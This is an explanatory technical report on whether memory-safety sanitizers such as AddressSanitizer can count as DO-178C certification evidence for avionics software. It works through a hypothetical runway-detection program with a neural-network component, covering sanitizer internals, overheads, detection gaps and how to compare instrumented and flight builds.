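# Memory-Safety Sanitizers and Runtime Monitors as Certification Evidence for Avionics Software with Learned Components

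## What certification authorities require of onboard software

Before an aircraft can enter service, an aviation authority has to accept the evidence that its onboard software, or avionics software, does its job safely. A memory-safety sanitizer is a compiler feature that adds checks to a test build of a program to report memory errors, such as a write past the end of an array, as they happen. No authority appears to have published guidance that mentions sanitizers, so a developer who wants to use one as evidence has to work out what its results would prove.

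Suppose a supplier is writing a C program that finds the runway in camera images during an approach. The program contains a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, in this case a neural network. The team compiles a second build with a sanitizer switched on, runs all its tests on that build with no error reports, and would like the authority to count the result. The sanitizer relies on instrumentation, the addition of probes or checks to a program so that engineers can observe it while it runs. As a result, the instrumented build runs more slowly, needs more memory and lays out its data differently from the flight build, the exact executable on the aircraft. The team has to explain what a clean run of the instrumented build proves about the flight build, and which of the authority's requirements that would help to meet.

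### The status of DO-178C

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certify complete aircraft or engines, including their software, and do not approve software by itself (Rushby, 2011, *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*). The authority first establishes which regulations apply, in consultation with the applicant (the company seeking approval). The applicant then proposes a means of compliance, which is a way of showing that the design meets those regulations.

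For software, applicants usually propose to follow DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA issued in December 2011. RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the equivalent ED-12C. *Explicate '78* (Holloway, 2015) describes compliance with the previous edition, DO-178B, as the primary route to approval for software on commercial aeroplanes for about two decades.

The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), an advisory circular known as AC 20-115D, presents DO-178C as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing compliance. Neither DO-178C nor the circular is a regulation, and using them is optional, but an applicant who chooses this route must follow the circular "in all applicable respects". EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) takes the same position. An applicant may use another method if it meets the relevant requirements,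 ensures an equivalent level of software safety, and has EASA's approval for each product.

So the runway team could, in principle, propose a complete alternative to DO-178C, but it would be odd to do that for one kind of test result. It is more realistic to stay with DO-178C and argue that the sanitizer run helps satisfy an existing requirement. The team cannot then substitute the run for a requirement it would rather skip.

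DO-178C leaves some room for unusual methods in section 12.3, "alternative methods", which discusses exhaustive input testing, independently written versions of the same software, reliability models and service history, but not sanitizers. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's own certification engineers that it labels as guidance and not policy, notes that applicants should agree such additional considerations with the authority case by case. In practice, applicants seek this agreement through the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, the document in which they set out how they will comply. Waiting until the tests have finished to mention a sanitizer is rather late.

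These terms date from 2017 and still apply. In its June status report, the FAA (2026) listed a successor, AC 20-115E, as a future deliverable and tied it to DO-395, an unfinished supplement on commercial and open-source software. In late November 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Advisory Circulars (ACs) Open for Comment* contained no draft of AC 20-115E.

### Software levels

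The amount of evidence an applicant must provide depends on what could happen if the software failed. Engineers assess the possible failures of each aircraft function, sort them by severity and assign the software a level from A to E. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, which US regulations define as preventing continued safe flight and landing. Level E is for software with no effect on safety.

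Each severity also has a tolerable rate. For catastrophic failures, the accepted figure is about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. Rushby derives it from a fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or roughly 10⁷ hours in total. Each aircraft has 10 systems, each with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, which makes 100 conditions. If none of them is to occur in the life of the fleet, each can occur no more than about once in 10⁹ hours.

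Nobody can test software for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. DO-178C instead sets objectives for correctness, such as showing that the code complies with its requirements, and applicants must meet more of them at the higher levels. Rushby calls this a conundrum because it is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower failure rate. DO-178C's approach is convenient for the runway team because a clean sanitizer run is evidence of correctness, and the team does not have to convert it into a failure rate.

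According to the FAA guide, DO-178C no longer includes the development of low-level requirements and source code among the objectives at Level D. Evidence about source code can therefore satisfy few objectives at that level, so sanitizer evidence is useful mainly at Levels A, B and C.

### Requirements-based tests and structural coverage

Development under DO-178C runs from requirements to code. High-level requirements define what the complete software should do, and low-level requirements define what each part should do, according to *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance* by AdaCore, which sells compilers and verification tools to avionics developers. For the runway finder, a high-level requirement might set how soon after each image the software must report a position, and a low-level requirement might state what one function does with an image that is too wide. Programmers turn the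 low-level requirements into source code, which a compiler and linker turn into executable object code, the form of the program that the processor runs.

In requirements-based testing, engineers write each test from a requirement and check that the executable object code behaves as the requirement states. They use both normal and abnormal inputs, preferably on the target computer, the hardware that will fly. A second build with a sanitizer switched on complicates this testing because its executable object code is different, even though the source code is the same.

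Structural coverage measures how much of the code's structure the requirements-based tests exercised. An FAA research report on object-oriented software gives it two purposes, which are to assess how complete those tests are and to help show that the software has no unintended function. DO-178C uses three main criteria. LDRA, which makes test tools, defines the two simpler ones on its page *DO-178C structural coverage analysis*. Statement coverage means that every executable statement has run at least once. Decision coverage means that every decision, such as the test in an "if" statement, has been both true and false. The most demanding criterion, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), also requires tests showing that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own.

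An example makes the difference clearer. Suppose the program runs its runway search only if the image is valid and either the aircraft is low or a test mode is on:

- Statement coverage of the search takes one test, in which the decision comes out true.
- Decision coverage takes two, one true and one false.
- MC/DC takes four. Start with a valid image, a low aircraft and test mode off, so that the search runs. Making the image invalid stops the search, which shows that validity matters. Going back to a valid image and raising the aircraft also stops it, which shows that height matters. Switching on test mode while the aircraft is still high starts it again.

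Trying every combination would take eight tests. (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, wrote NASA's introduction to the criterion, with authors from industry and the FAA.)

The table lists these demands by level. The failure conditions, rates and DO-178B objective counts are from Rushby. The coverage column follows Verifysoft's *DO-178B Certifications for avionics software with Testwell CTC++ Test Coverage Analyzer*, a vendor's summary of the same edition. DO-178C keeps these coverage criteria for each level.

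| Level | Worst failure condition | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178B | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 66 | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 65 | Statement and decision |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 57 | Statement |
| D | Minor | – | 28 | None |
| E | No safety effect | – | – | None |

Levels A to C also require coverage of data coupling and control coupling, the ways software components depend on one another's data and calls.

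Code with full test coverage can still contain memory errors. If a loop copies an image into a buffer, a test with one normal-sized image executes every statement in the loop, but the same statements will write past the end of the buffer if the image is too wide. Random inputs may find bugs worth fixing, but a team cannot use them to meet its coverage targets, because any test that counts towards coverage must trace to a requirement.

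### Objectives instead of techniques

DO-178C gives its guidance as objectives, activities that can satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence. Rushby contrasts this with prescriptive standards, which mandate particular methods. An objectives-based standard specifies what developers must achieve and leaves them to decide how. This is practical because DO-178 has had only three revisions since 1982, while programming and testing methods change much faster.

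Certification credit is an authority's acceptance that a piece of evidence satisfies, or helps to satisfy, a stated objective. It follows that a tool earns no credit simply by being good at finding bugs. The absence of sanitizers from DO-178C is not a rejection of them either. The applicant has to name an objective and show how the evidence bears on it. (If the applicant also wants to rely on a tool's output without checking it, the tool may itself need qualification, a separate process under a companion document, DO-330.)

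Rushby argues that alternative methods are hard to justify under DO-178B because an applicant has to satisfy the intent of its objectives, which the standard mostly leaves unstated. Besides its apparent purpose of making testing thorough, MC/DC forces developers to write very detailed requirements and exposes code that no test can reach, because the tests come from requirements while coverage is measured on the code. A substitute that delivered only thorough testing would lose both of these benefits. Holloway makes a related point about DO-178C, whose overall argument for safety is implicit. A team offering sanitizer results in place of an established activity would face the same problem. Offering them in addition to that activity is much easier to defend, because none of its benefits are lost.

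### Where memory errors fall

DO-178C has no objective named memory safety. The nearest is the "accuracy and consistency" of source code, which AdaCore identifies as objective 6 in the table on coding and integration. In *Relation to safety standards*, AbsInt, which sells code analysers, includes stack usage, worst-case execution timing and the absence of run-time errors in this objective. An out-of-bounds write is one such error. Uninitialised variables also fall under this objective, and Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* recommends finding them with data-flow analysis, which examines the code without running it.

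Sanitizers fit this objective awkwardly, because applicants normally meet it by reviewing and analysing source code, whereas a sanitizer checks only what happens during the tests. However, according to the FAA guide, DO-178C includes a new paragraph on what to do when reviews and analyses alone cannot completely satisfy an objective of this kind. The runway team could argue that its run, alongside an analysis, fills such a gap. The guide does not mention sanitizers, so the team would have to make that case itself.

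Sanitizers are better suited to robustness tests, which use abnormal inputs and conditions. Suppose a test supplies an image that is too wide, causing the software to write outside the intended memory. The write may land in memory that nothing else is using, in which case the test would pass without a sanitizer to report the error. DO-178C treats robustness tests as requirements-based, so if no requirement states what the software should do with such an image, the team should write one.

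Section 6.4.3 of DO-178C comes closest to describing what a sanitizer does. It covers three methods of requirements-based testing and lists the errors that each typically reveals. These include stack overflow and partitioning violations for tests of software and hardware together; faulty initialisation and corrupted data, especially global data, for tests of software components together; and mishandled violations of array limits for tests of individual components. A developer can therefore claim, probably soundly, that a sanitizer makes the required tests better at finding errors they should find anyway. However, the lists are not themselves objectives, and the testing objectives concern executable object code, so the uninstrumented program still has to pass its own tests.

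AdaCore describes a similar practice for Ada, a programming language whose compilers insert run-time checks automatically. Developers can keep the checks during testing and remove them for production once verification has made them confident the checks are unnecessary. This is close to what the runway team wants to do, but it is advice from a vendor, not a ruling from a certification authority.

### Shared computers and runtime monitors

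The runway finder may have to share its computer. In integrated modular avionics, several applications run on shared hardware instead of in separate boxes. The FAA issued a draft circular, *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*, on 4 May 2026, according to *Final Documents/Your Two Cents* (2026), a digest of notices from the trade association ARSA. In the draft, the FAA asks for isolation between functions equivalent to what separate boxes would provide, even when hardware fails or software contains design errors. ARINC 653 is the standard interface for operating systems that provide such separation. Each application runs in a partition with fixed memory and fixed windows of processor time, so that a fault in one application should not take memory or time from the others. An instrumented build must stay within the same limits, although it needs more memory and processor time than an uninstrumented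 one.

A runtime monitor is onboard software that checks a component's inputs, internal state or outputs and triggers a response when a condition fails. For the runway finder, it might reject a reported position that jumps too far between two images. DO-178C lists safety monitoring as an architectural consideration. The monitor is part of the flight build, so the applicant must verify it along with the rest of the onboard software.

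## How memory-safety sanitizers work and what they miss

A C program can read or write any address it computes, and the language does not require a check that the address belongs to the right object. When a program writes outside the right object, as the runway finder does when it copies an image that is too wide, the processor's memory protection stops the write only if it falls outside the memory assigned to the program.

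Memory errors are either spatial or temporal. A spatial error is an access outside the object that the program meant to use, like the copy above. A temporal error is an access to an object that no longer exists, such as a read from freed memory. AddressSanitizer (ASan), probably the most popular sanitizer, checks for both kinds and comes with Clang and GCC, the two main open-source C compilers.

### AddressSanitizer step by step

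ASan combines a compiler pass, which adds a check before memory accesses, with a runtime library, which replaces the program's memory allocator and prints the error reports (Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, *AddressSanitizer*, 2012).

Both parts rely on shadow memory, a table with one byte for every eight bytes of the program's own memory. To find the shadow byte for an address, the program divides the address by 8 and adds a constant offset:

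shadow address = (address / 8) + offset

The offset is fixed for each platform, so the program needs only a shift and an addition to find the right entry.

One shadow byte is enough because objects start at multiples of eight. If part of an eight-byte word is off limits, it is always the end of the word, which leaves nine possible states:

- 0 means that the program may use all eight bytes.
- A value k from 1 to 7 means that it may use only the first k bytes.
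- A negative value means that it may use none of them. Different negative values stand for different reasons, such as freed memory.

ASan then leaves gaps, called redzones, around the program's objects and "poisons" them by giving their shadow bytes negative values. On the heap, the replacement allocator adds the redzones. For local variables, each function poisons the redzones when it starts and unpoisons them before it returns. The compiler lays out redzones for global variables, and the runtime library poisons them when the program starts. When the program frees a block, the allocator poisons the whole block and puts it in a quarantine queue, so any access through a leftover pointer to the block hits poisoned memory for some time afterwards.

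The check itself is short. An eight-byte access is valid only if its shadow byte is 0. For smaller accesses, the compiler inserts the equivalent of this code:

```c
k = *shadow_address;
if (k != 0 && (address % 8) + size > k)
    report_error();
```

Suppose a 13-byte buffer starts at address 0x40001000 on a 32-bit Linux computer, where the 2012 version of ASan used an offset of 0x20000000. The buffer's first shadow byte is at 0x28000200 and holds 0, because the program may use all of bytes 0 to 7. The next shadow byte holds 5, because the program may use only the first five of the next eight bytes, which are bytes 8 to 12.

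A four-byte read at index 8 covers bytes 8 to 11. The address is a multiple of 8, so the check computes 0 + 4 = 4, which does not exceed 5, and ASan allows the read. A four-byte read at index 10 covers bytes 10 to 13, and byte 13 is outside the buffer. The check computes 2 + 4 = 6, which exceeds 5, so ASan reports an error.

The ordinary build would not crash on the second read if the processor accepts four-byte reads at such addresses. Allocators normally round 13 bytes up to 16, so byte 13 is harmless padding. The program would get a value with one meaningless byte, and the test might still pass.

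ASan reports the error before the access takes place. *AddressSanitizer*, the manual from LLVM, the open-source project that develops Clang, includes a sample report for a program that reads four bytes from a block it has already freed. The report gives the address, the size of the access and the line of code, followed by the places where the program freed and allocated the block. The program then exits with an error code. LLVM chose to stop at the first error because a program with corrupted memory is in an inconsistent state and later reports could be misleading. A test run therefore produces at most one ASan report, and the runway team would have to fix each error and run the test again to check for more.

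The compiler adds the checks after most of its optimisations, so ASan does not check accesses that the optimiser has already removed. Compilers also sometimes merge several small reads into a wider one that harmlessly extends past the end of an object. ASan would report this as an error, so Serebryany and colleagues partly disabled the optimisation in ASan builds. As a result, some of the program's own instructions can differ between the instrumented build and the flight build, in addition to the added checks.

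### Sanitizers for other errors

MemorySanitizer detects when a program reads memory that it has allocated but never written, which ASan does not. Suppose the runway finder sets a "runway found" flag only after a successful search. If it reads the flag after a failed search, it gets whatever was in memory before. According to LLVM's *MemorySanitizer*, the tool reports an uninitialised value when the program uses it to choose a branch, uses it as a pointer, passes it to a function or returns it from one. An option called origin tracking also shows where the value came from, which helps when the program has copied it several times.

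MemorySanitizer is harder to introduce than ASan because the team has to compile everything with it, including libraries. If an uninstrumented library fills a buffer, MemorySanitizer does not track the writes and may falsely report the contents as uninitialised. Its runtime library handles more than 70 common C library functions, but a supplier's precompiled image library could still cause false reports.

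UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer (UBSan) checks for operations whose result the C language does not define. These include adding 1 to the largest signed integer, shifting a number by too many bits, and converting a floating-point number to an integer type too small to hold it. The last could easily happen in the runway finder if it computes a position as a floating-point number and stores it as a 16-bit integer. UBSan also checks array indexes, but only where the compiler can determine the array's size.

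LLVM's *UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer* describes the checks as having a small runtime overhead and no effect on memory layout, which makes UBSan the least intrusive of the three. After most errors, UBSan prints a report and lets the program continue, so a test could produce the right output and pass while the report goes unread in the log. The team can avoid this with a compiler option that makes the program exit on any error.

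ThreadSanitizer and RealtimeSanitizer also matter for real-time software. ThreadSanitizer looks for data races, in which two threads access the same memory without coordinating and at least one writes to it. It records every memory access, and its developer Vyukov (2013) reported early slowdowns of 1.8 to 3.4 times on three test programs. RealtimeSanitizer looks for calls that can take an unpredictable amount of time. A programmer marks a function as "nonblocking", which LLVM defines as never waiting for a lock, allocating heap memory or throwing an exception. If that function, or anything it calls, allocates memory or takes a lock, the program stops with a report.

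The example in LLVM's *RealtimeSanitizer* is a marked function that resizes a standard C++ list, which allocates memory internally. This kind of mistake is easy to overlook in code review because the allocation is several calls down, in library code. LLVM describes the tool's slowdown as negligible. However, RealtimeSanitizer does not measure time, so it does not report a loop that runs too long without making a forbidden call. It therefore cannot replace worst-case execution time analysis.

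### Slowdown and memory use

In 2012, Serebryany and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 73% on SPEC CPU2006, a standard set of benchmark programs. The worst program took 2.67 times as long. Memory use rose to 3.37 times the original, and the executables were 2.5 times as large on average. They used small redzones and no quarantine for these measurements, settings that catch fewer errors than the defaults.

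*PTSan* (Davis, Lahtinen and Gordon, 2026) measured ASan on the newer SPEC CPU 2017 programs. With ASan, the programs took 117.4% longer on average and used 3.33 times as much memory. The benchmarks, computers and settings all differ from those used in 2012, so this does not show that ASan has become slower. Both results are close to LLVM's estimate of a typical twofold slowdown.

For avionics, the average memory figure can be misleading because memory use grows by a much larger factor in small programs. One benchmark in the 2026 tests used 31 MiB normally and over a gigabyte with ASan. In 2012, the worst case went from 17 MB to 371 MB. Stack use can also increase up to threefold, according to LLVM. The runway team should measure its own program to find out whether the instrumented build fits its partition, rather than multiply normal memory use by three.

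*RangeSanitizer* (Gorter and Giuffrida, 2025) reduces the overhead of redzone checks by checking ranges more efficiently. Davis and colleagues measured its overhead at 50.6% on 13 of the SPEC CPU 2017 programs, but it still tripled memory use.

### Memory tagging and sampling

Memory tagging detects errors without redzones. LLVM's *Hardware-assisted AddressSanitizer Design Documentation* describes one version, HWASan, which mainly targets 64-bit Arm processors. These processors ignore the top eight bits of a pointer, so software can store a tag there. HWASan works as follows:

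1. When the program creates an object, HWASan gives it a tag and writes the tag into the pointer's spare bits.
2. It records the same tag for the object's memory in a shadow table.
3. Before each access, the program compares the pointer's tag with the memory's tag and stops if they differ.
4. When the program frees the object, HWASan changes the memory's tag, so that old pointers no longer match.

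HWASan can miss an error when two objects have the same tag by chance. It misses roughly one error in 256 with 8-bit tags and one in 16 with 4-bit tags. Heap objects get random tags, so repeating a test may catch a heap error that an earlier run missed. Repetition does not help with global variables, because HWASan derives their tags from the path of the source file. Results that can change between runs are also awkward to present to a certification authority, since a reviewer who repeats the test may get a different result.

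HWASan needs extra instructions to compare the tags, whereas Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) compares them in hardware, using a 4-bit tag for every 16 bytes of memory. The personal blog mohakchugh.is-a.dev gives a processor overhead of 5–15% when MTE is set to stop the program exactly at the faulty access, and 1–3% when it may report the error slightly later. These figures come from a phone chip running Android and are at best a rough guide to an avionics computer.

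Sampling adds even less overhead. By default, GWP-ASan randomly selects about one in 5,000 heap allocations and places each between two inaccessible pages of memory, so that the processor raises an exception if the program runs off either end. If a test always overflows one particular heap block, the team would have to run it about 3,500 times for an even chance of catching the error. Sampling makes sense for software on millions of phones or servers, where some copy will eventually catch the error. In a certification test campaign, a clean run with GWP-ASan would provide almost no evidence of memory safety, and LLVM's *GWP-ASan* recommends ASan for testing.

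The table shows the sanitizers' overhead and LLVM's position on their production use, meaning use in released software. The figures are from LLVM, except for ASan's memory use, which is from Davis and colleagues.

| Tool | Typical slowdown | Memory use | Production use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddressSanitizer | 2× | 3.33× | Not intended |
| MemorySanitizer | 3× | 2×, or 3× with origin tracking | Not intended |
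| UBSan | Small | – | Possible with a minimal runtime library or none |
| RealtimeSanitizer | Negligible | – | – |
| HWASan | – | About 6% more with 16-byte alignment, plus padding | Not intended |
| GWP-ASan | Very low | About 40 KiB more per process | Intended |

LLVM advises against using ASan, MemorySanitizer and HWASan in production for security reasons. LLVM did not design their runtime libraries to resist attackers, and linking them into a released program may make it easier to attack. This advice does not cover airworthiness. UBSan's "trap mode", for example, needs no runtime library, but the program typically terminates when a check fails. That may be the right response on a web server, but terminating the runway finder during an approach would leave the aircraft without that function. The runway team's plan to use sanitizers only in a test build is consistent with LLVM's advice,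 but the flight software will have none of these checks.

### What a clean run proves

A clean ASan run proves that, for the inputs tested, every instrumented memory access on the executed paths passed ASan's checks, which cover only certain kinds of error.

If no test supplies an image that is too wide, ASan reports no error, even if the tests achieve full structural coverage of the copying loop. Detection can also depend on the order in which threads run. Serebryany and colleagues note that if one thread frees memory while another is using it, ASan may catch the error but is not guaranteed to.

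ASan may leave some memory accesses unchecked. It does not instrument precompiled libraries, although it intercepts some standard functions, such as those that copy blocks of memory. It can also miss accesses in assembly code. Developers can switch off the checks for chosen functions or files, so a clean result means little without the list of exclusions. It would be sensible for the runway team to submit that list with its results, along with the compiler options and the sanitizer's settings.

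An error report from ASan is much stronger evidence than a clean run. The LLVM project does not expect ASan to give false alarms, apart from one optional check on C++ containers that is prone to them, so a report almost certainly identifies a real error in the source code. The code may still contain errors after a clean run.

*Dynamic Analysis of ARINC 653 RTOS with LLVM* (2021) describes porting LLVM's sanitizers to JetOS, an avionics operating system. According to the paper, instrumented tests show that certain classes of error do not arise "under certain circumstances", but they do not guarantee correct code. The paper also reports that the tools work better with better tests. This is encouraging for avionics, where DO-178C already requires thorough testing, but a claim about every possible input still needs static analysis or proof.

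### Errors that AddressSanitizer misses

ASan can miss a memory error even when a test triggers it in instrumented code. It checks whether an address is valid, but not whether the address belongs to the intended object, so it does not detect erroneous accesses to valid memory.

This can happen inside a single structure. Suppose the runway finder stores a row of pixels next to its result:

```c
struct frame {
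    char pixels[16];
    int  runway_found;
};
```

If a function writes 17 bytes into `pixels`, the last byte changes `runway_found`. ASan doesn't report the error because both fields are in the same 20-byte structure, whose shadow bytes (0, 0 and 4) mark all 20 bytes as valid. The software may then report a runway that it has not detected.

ASan could catch this error only with a redzone between the two fields, which would change the structure's layout and break code that depends on it. UBSan can catch the error if the code indexes `pixels` directly, because the compiler can check the index against the array's declared size of 16 elements. UBSan will probably miss the error if the code passes a pointer to a general copying function, which has no record of the array's size. The team would need to look for this error in other ways, especially if it keeps most of its data in a few large structures.

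An access can also jump over a redzone. In an example from Serebryany and colleagues, a program allocates a 100-byte block and a 1,000-byte block, then writes to index 500 of the first. The write may land inside the second block, and ASan allows it because that memory is valid. Larger redzones make this less likely but use more memory.

Davis and colleagues describe a recent case in ImageMagick, a widely used image-processing program. An attacker could move the next write position far beyond the end of a buffer. ImageMagick then enlarged the buffer by only the length of the new data, ignoring the distance to the new position, and wrote the data at that position. Davis and colleagues wrote a small test program that directed this write into another live object, and neither ASan nor RangeSanitizer reported it.

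They had to adjust their test before it worked under ASan, because ASan's allocator places objects differently. The runway team would face the same problem. A bad index might land in a redzone in the instrumented build but in valid data in the flight build, in which case ASan catches a real error. If the index instead lands in valid data in the instrumented build, ASan can miss an error that would have crashed the flight build.

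Vintila, Zieris and Horsch (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Memory Safety Sanitizers*, measured how much these gaps matter. They generated 232 small C programs, each with one deliberate memory error, and ran them with 16 sanitizers. They also ran the programs without a sanitizer, because modern computers stop some errors by themselves. The table shows the results for ASan.

| Type of error | Stopped without a sanitizer | Stopped with ASan |
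|---|---|---|
| Running continuously past either end of an object | 40% | 77.7% |
| Jumping directly to another object or field | 25% | 25% |
| Treating an object as a larger type | 40% | 60% |
| Using memory after its lifetime has ended | 0% | 50% |
| Freeing the same memory twice | 0% | 100% |
| Freeing an invalid pointer | 0% | 100% |

ASan made no difference to direct jumps. It caught uses of expired memory only if the program had not yet reused that memory. Vintila and colleagues also found that ASan places redzones only after global variables, so it can miss an access just before the first one. The percentages describe a designed set of test programs and do not measure how often each error occurs in real software. Some of these errors cannot occur in a program that never frees memory.

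A different kind of sanitizer can close the second gap by tracking which object each pointer belongs to. PTSan, by Davis and colleagues, stores an object number in the top 16 bits of each pointer and looks up that object's start and size before each access. A write that jumps into another object fails the check because the pointer still carries the original object's number. They report an average overhead of 57.2% on SPEC CPU 2017 and almost no extra memory. PTSan detected all 126 errors between objects in Vintila and colleagues' test set, as well as the ImageMagick write.

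PTSan's low memory use would suit an avionics partition, but the tool is new, and its developers made these measurements themselves. It can track only about 65,000 live objects at a time, and 7 of the 17 SPEC programs exceeded that limit. It also treats a structure as a single object, so it missed all 42 test cases in which an error stayed inside a structure. For the same reason, it would not catch the write from `pixels` into `runway_found`.

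## What the authorities accept from tests on instrumented builds

Avionics developers already use tests on instrumented builds as certification evidence, because this is how they usually measure structural coverage. According to LDRA, they typically copy the source code, insert function calls that record which parts run, and run the requirements-based tests on the copy. The results support the approval of the flight build, even though the instrumented copy never flies. The runway team wants its sanitizer results to count similarly.

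Instrumenting code to measure coverage is common. *Software Verification Tools Assessment Study* (Santhanam, Chilenski and colleagues, 2007), a survey for the FAA, identified 31 commercial coverage tools. Most measured coverage on source code, many by inserting probes.

### The condition for using an instrumented build

According to the NASA tutorial by Hayhurst and colleagues, instrumentation changes the code, so developers who want to rely on an instrumented build must first show that the instrumentation does not conceal or introduce an error. They usually do this by running the same tests on the original and instrumented code and comparing the results. Other methods are possible, but the tutorial does not describe any.

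When instrumentation introduces an error, it is mostly a nuisance, because the team spends time investigating a failure that would never happen in flight. It is dangerous for instrumentation to conceal an error, because a team that tested only the instrumented build could approve software that fails on the aircraft.

The comparison works only if engineers can observe the same results in both builds. Suppose the instrumented runway finder logs the edges it detects in each image, while the flight build outputs only the final position. The team can compare the positions but not the edges, so it might miss a difference in the edges that did not affect the position in those tests.

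Even with a perfect match, a coverage tool shows only that the tests cover the instrumented code, and engineers assume that the same tests cover the original code. Hayhurst and colleagues note that whether this assumption holds depends on the combination of instrumentation method and compiler.

The tutorial has FAA and industry co-authors, and an FAA research centre supported it, but it was written for DO-178B and states that it "does not constitute regulatory software policy or guidance". The runway team can cite it as a well-informed account of normal practice, but the FAA has no obligation to follow it. It appeared 11 years before the first paper on ASan, so its omission of sanitizers is not evidence for or against their use.

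### How instrumentation changes a program

An ideal probe would add a small overhead and change nothing else. Hayhurst and colleagues list several ways real probes fall short of this, and most of them apply to sanitizers too.

The first is memory. Extra code and data can move parts of the program across the boundaries of memory pages, the blocks in which the processor manages memory. A component that is already short of memory may not run. ASan roughly triples memory use, so this is a bigger problem with ASan than with a typical coverage tool.

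Probes also use processor time, which can change the results of real-time calculations. Suppose the runway finder skips an image if it is still processing the previous one, and averages the positions from the last five images it processed. If the probes halve its speed, it processes half as many images, so the average covers twice as much of the approach. The instrumented and uninstrumented builds would then report different positions even if neither contained an error.

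Engineers may have to disable hardware monitors before the instrumented code will run, such as a watchdog timer that restarts the computer if the software takes too long to respond. Disabling a monitor creates another difference between the builds. The probes may also need a communication channel to send their data out of the computer. ASan has a similar need, since an avionics computer may have nowhere to print an error report.

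Hardware probes avoid most of these effects because they monitor the processor without adding code. But they generally record which instructions the processor fetches, and a processor with cache memory may fetch an instruction it never executes.

Instrumentation can change the code that the compiler generates for the rest of the program. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of an expression that calls two functions, A and B, where B depends on a side effect of A. In the ordinary build, the compiled code always calls A first and the program works. With probes added, it calls B first and the program fails, for reasons unrelated to timing or memory use.

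The runway finder could have the same problem in a line such as this:

```c
width = read_scale() * measure_edges();
```

Suppose `read_scale` loads a calibration value that `measure_edges` then uses. C lets the compiler choose the order of the two calls. If the instrumented build fails because it calls `measure_edges` first, the fault is in the source code, not the instrumentation, because the code relies on an order that C does not guarantee. A compiler update could break the flight build in the same way, so the team should fix the code.

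Finally, the instrumented build may need a different compiler, linker or target computer. If the project does not use Clang or GCC for the flight build, the ASan run would test the same source code built with a different compiler. Hayhurst and colleagues recommend assessing how closely the instrumented build reproduces the original results before deciding what role the tool should have.

### Comparing the two builds

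EASA gave similar advice about test environments in general in *Software Aspects of Certification* (2011), a proposed memorandum for DO-178B projects. The agency asks applicants to explain how their test environment differs from the hardware and software that will fly. For each difference, they must justify why it does not prevent them from meeting each objective. They also need a process for deciding which tests to repeat when the environment changes.

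Neither document contains a complete procedure for comparing two builds, but together they suggest the following one for the runway team:

1. Record the configuration of both builds, including the source version, compiler, linker, options, libraries and target computer. For the instrumented build, add the sanitizer's settings and the list of code that it does not check.
2. Run the requirements-based tests on the flight build and compare each result with the expected result, which comes from the requirement.
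3. Run the same tests with the same inputs on the instrumented build and compare the results with the same expected results.
4. Compare the two builds' results with each other.
5. Explain every difference, even if both results pass.
6. After a change to the source code, tools or test equipment, decide which tests to repeat on each build and record the reasons.

Step 4 matters because requirements allow some tolerance. Suppose a requirement allows the reported position to be wrong by up to 5 metres. For one test image, the flight build is wrong by 1 metre and the instrumented build by 4. Both pass, but they should report nearly the same position because they run the same calculation on the same image. The cause of the difference might be harmless, such as a skipped image, or it might be an uninitialised variable whose value depends on the memory layout.

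The table shows the likely meaning of each combination of results.

| Flight build | Instrumented build | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass, no report | The instrumentation did not disturb this test | Keep both results |
| Pass | Sanitizer report | The source code contains an error with no visible effect in the flight build | Fix it, rebuild both versions and repeat the affected tests |
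| Pass | Fail, no report | Timing, compiler output or the environment changed the result, or the code contains an error that the sanitizer does not detect | Find the cause before relying on the instrumented results |
| Fail | Pass, no report | The instrumentation concealed an error | Fix the error and look for other code that depends on timing or layout |
| Fail | Fail or sanitizer report | The source code probably contains an error | Fix it and repeat the tests on both builds |

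The fourth row gives the practical reason why the flight build must pass by itself. The formal reason is that the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), an order for its certification staff, includes the executable object code in the type design, the approved definition of the product. The instrumented build contains different object code, so it is outside the type design. A pass on that build cannot show that the approved executable works, and a build that runs at half speed cannot show that the approved executable meets its deadlines.

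The FAA has applied similar reasoning to simulation. Under AC 20-115C, the predecessor of its current circular, applicants who wanted to combine simulation of a software model with tests on the target computer had to show that the combination would detect every error the target tests alone could detect. EASA's *Software Aspects of Certification* (2013), a later version of the memorandum, adopts the same rule.

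The rule is a useful standard for sanitizers, although it does not cover them. Sanitizer runs would meet it if they were added to the ordinary tests, but would probably fail it if they replaced those tests, because ASan can miss an error that would crash the flight build.

The team also has to avoid mixing up the two builds. Before system tests for certification credit, FAA inspectors check that the build and load files came from the controlled software library. They also verify the part number, version and any data integrity checks in the equipment. Giving the instrumented build its own part number would be a sensible way to keep anyone from loading it on an aircraft by mistake.

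### Source-code and object-code coverage

Developers have long debated whether to measure coverage on source code or object code. The debate matters for sanitizers because it concerns how far a result about one form of a program applies to another.

DO-178B defines its coverage criteria in terms of source-code statements and decisions. At Level A, it requires additional verification of any object code that developers cannot trace directly to the source. Parasoft, another test-tool vendor, gives the example of stack-smashing protection, in which the compiler adds a check at the end of a function for overwritten stack memory. No source statement corresponds to this check, and ordinary tests may never trigger its failure branch. Parasoft recommends instrumenting the production executable and manipulating its state to reach the branch.

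The runway team would face this problem if it left UBSan's checks in the flight build. The compiler would add many branches that correct software never takes, and at Level A the team would have to verify them. The team can avoid this work by keeping the checks in a test build.

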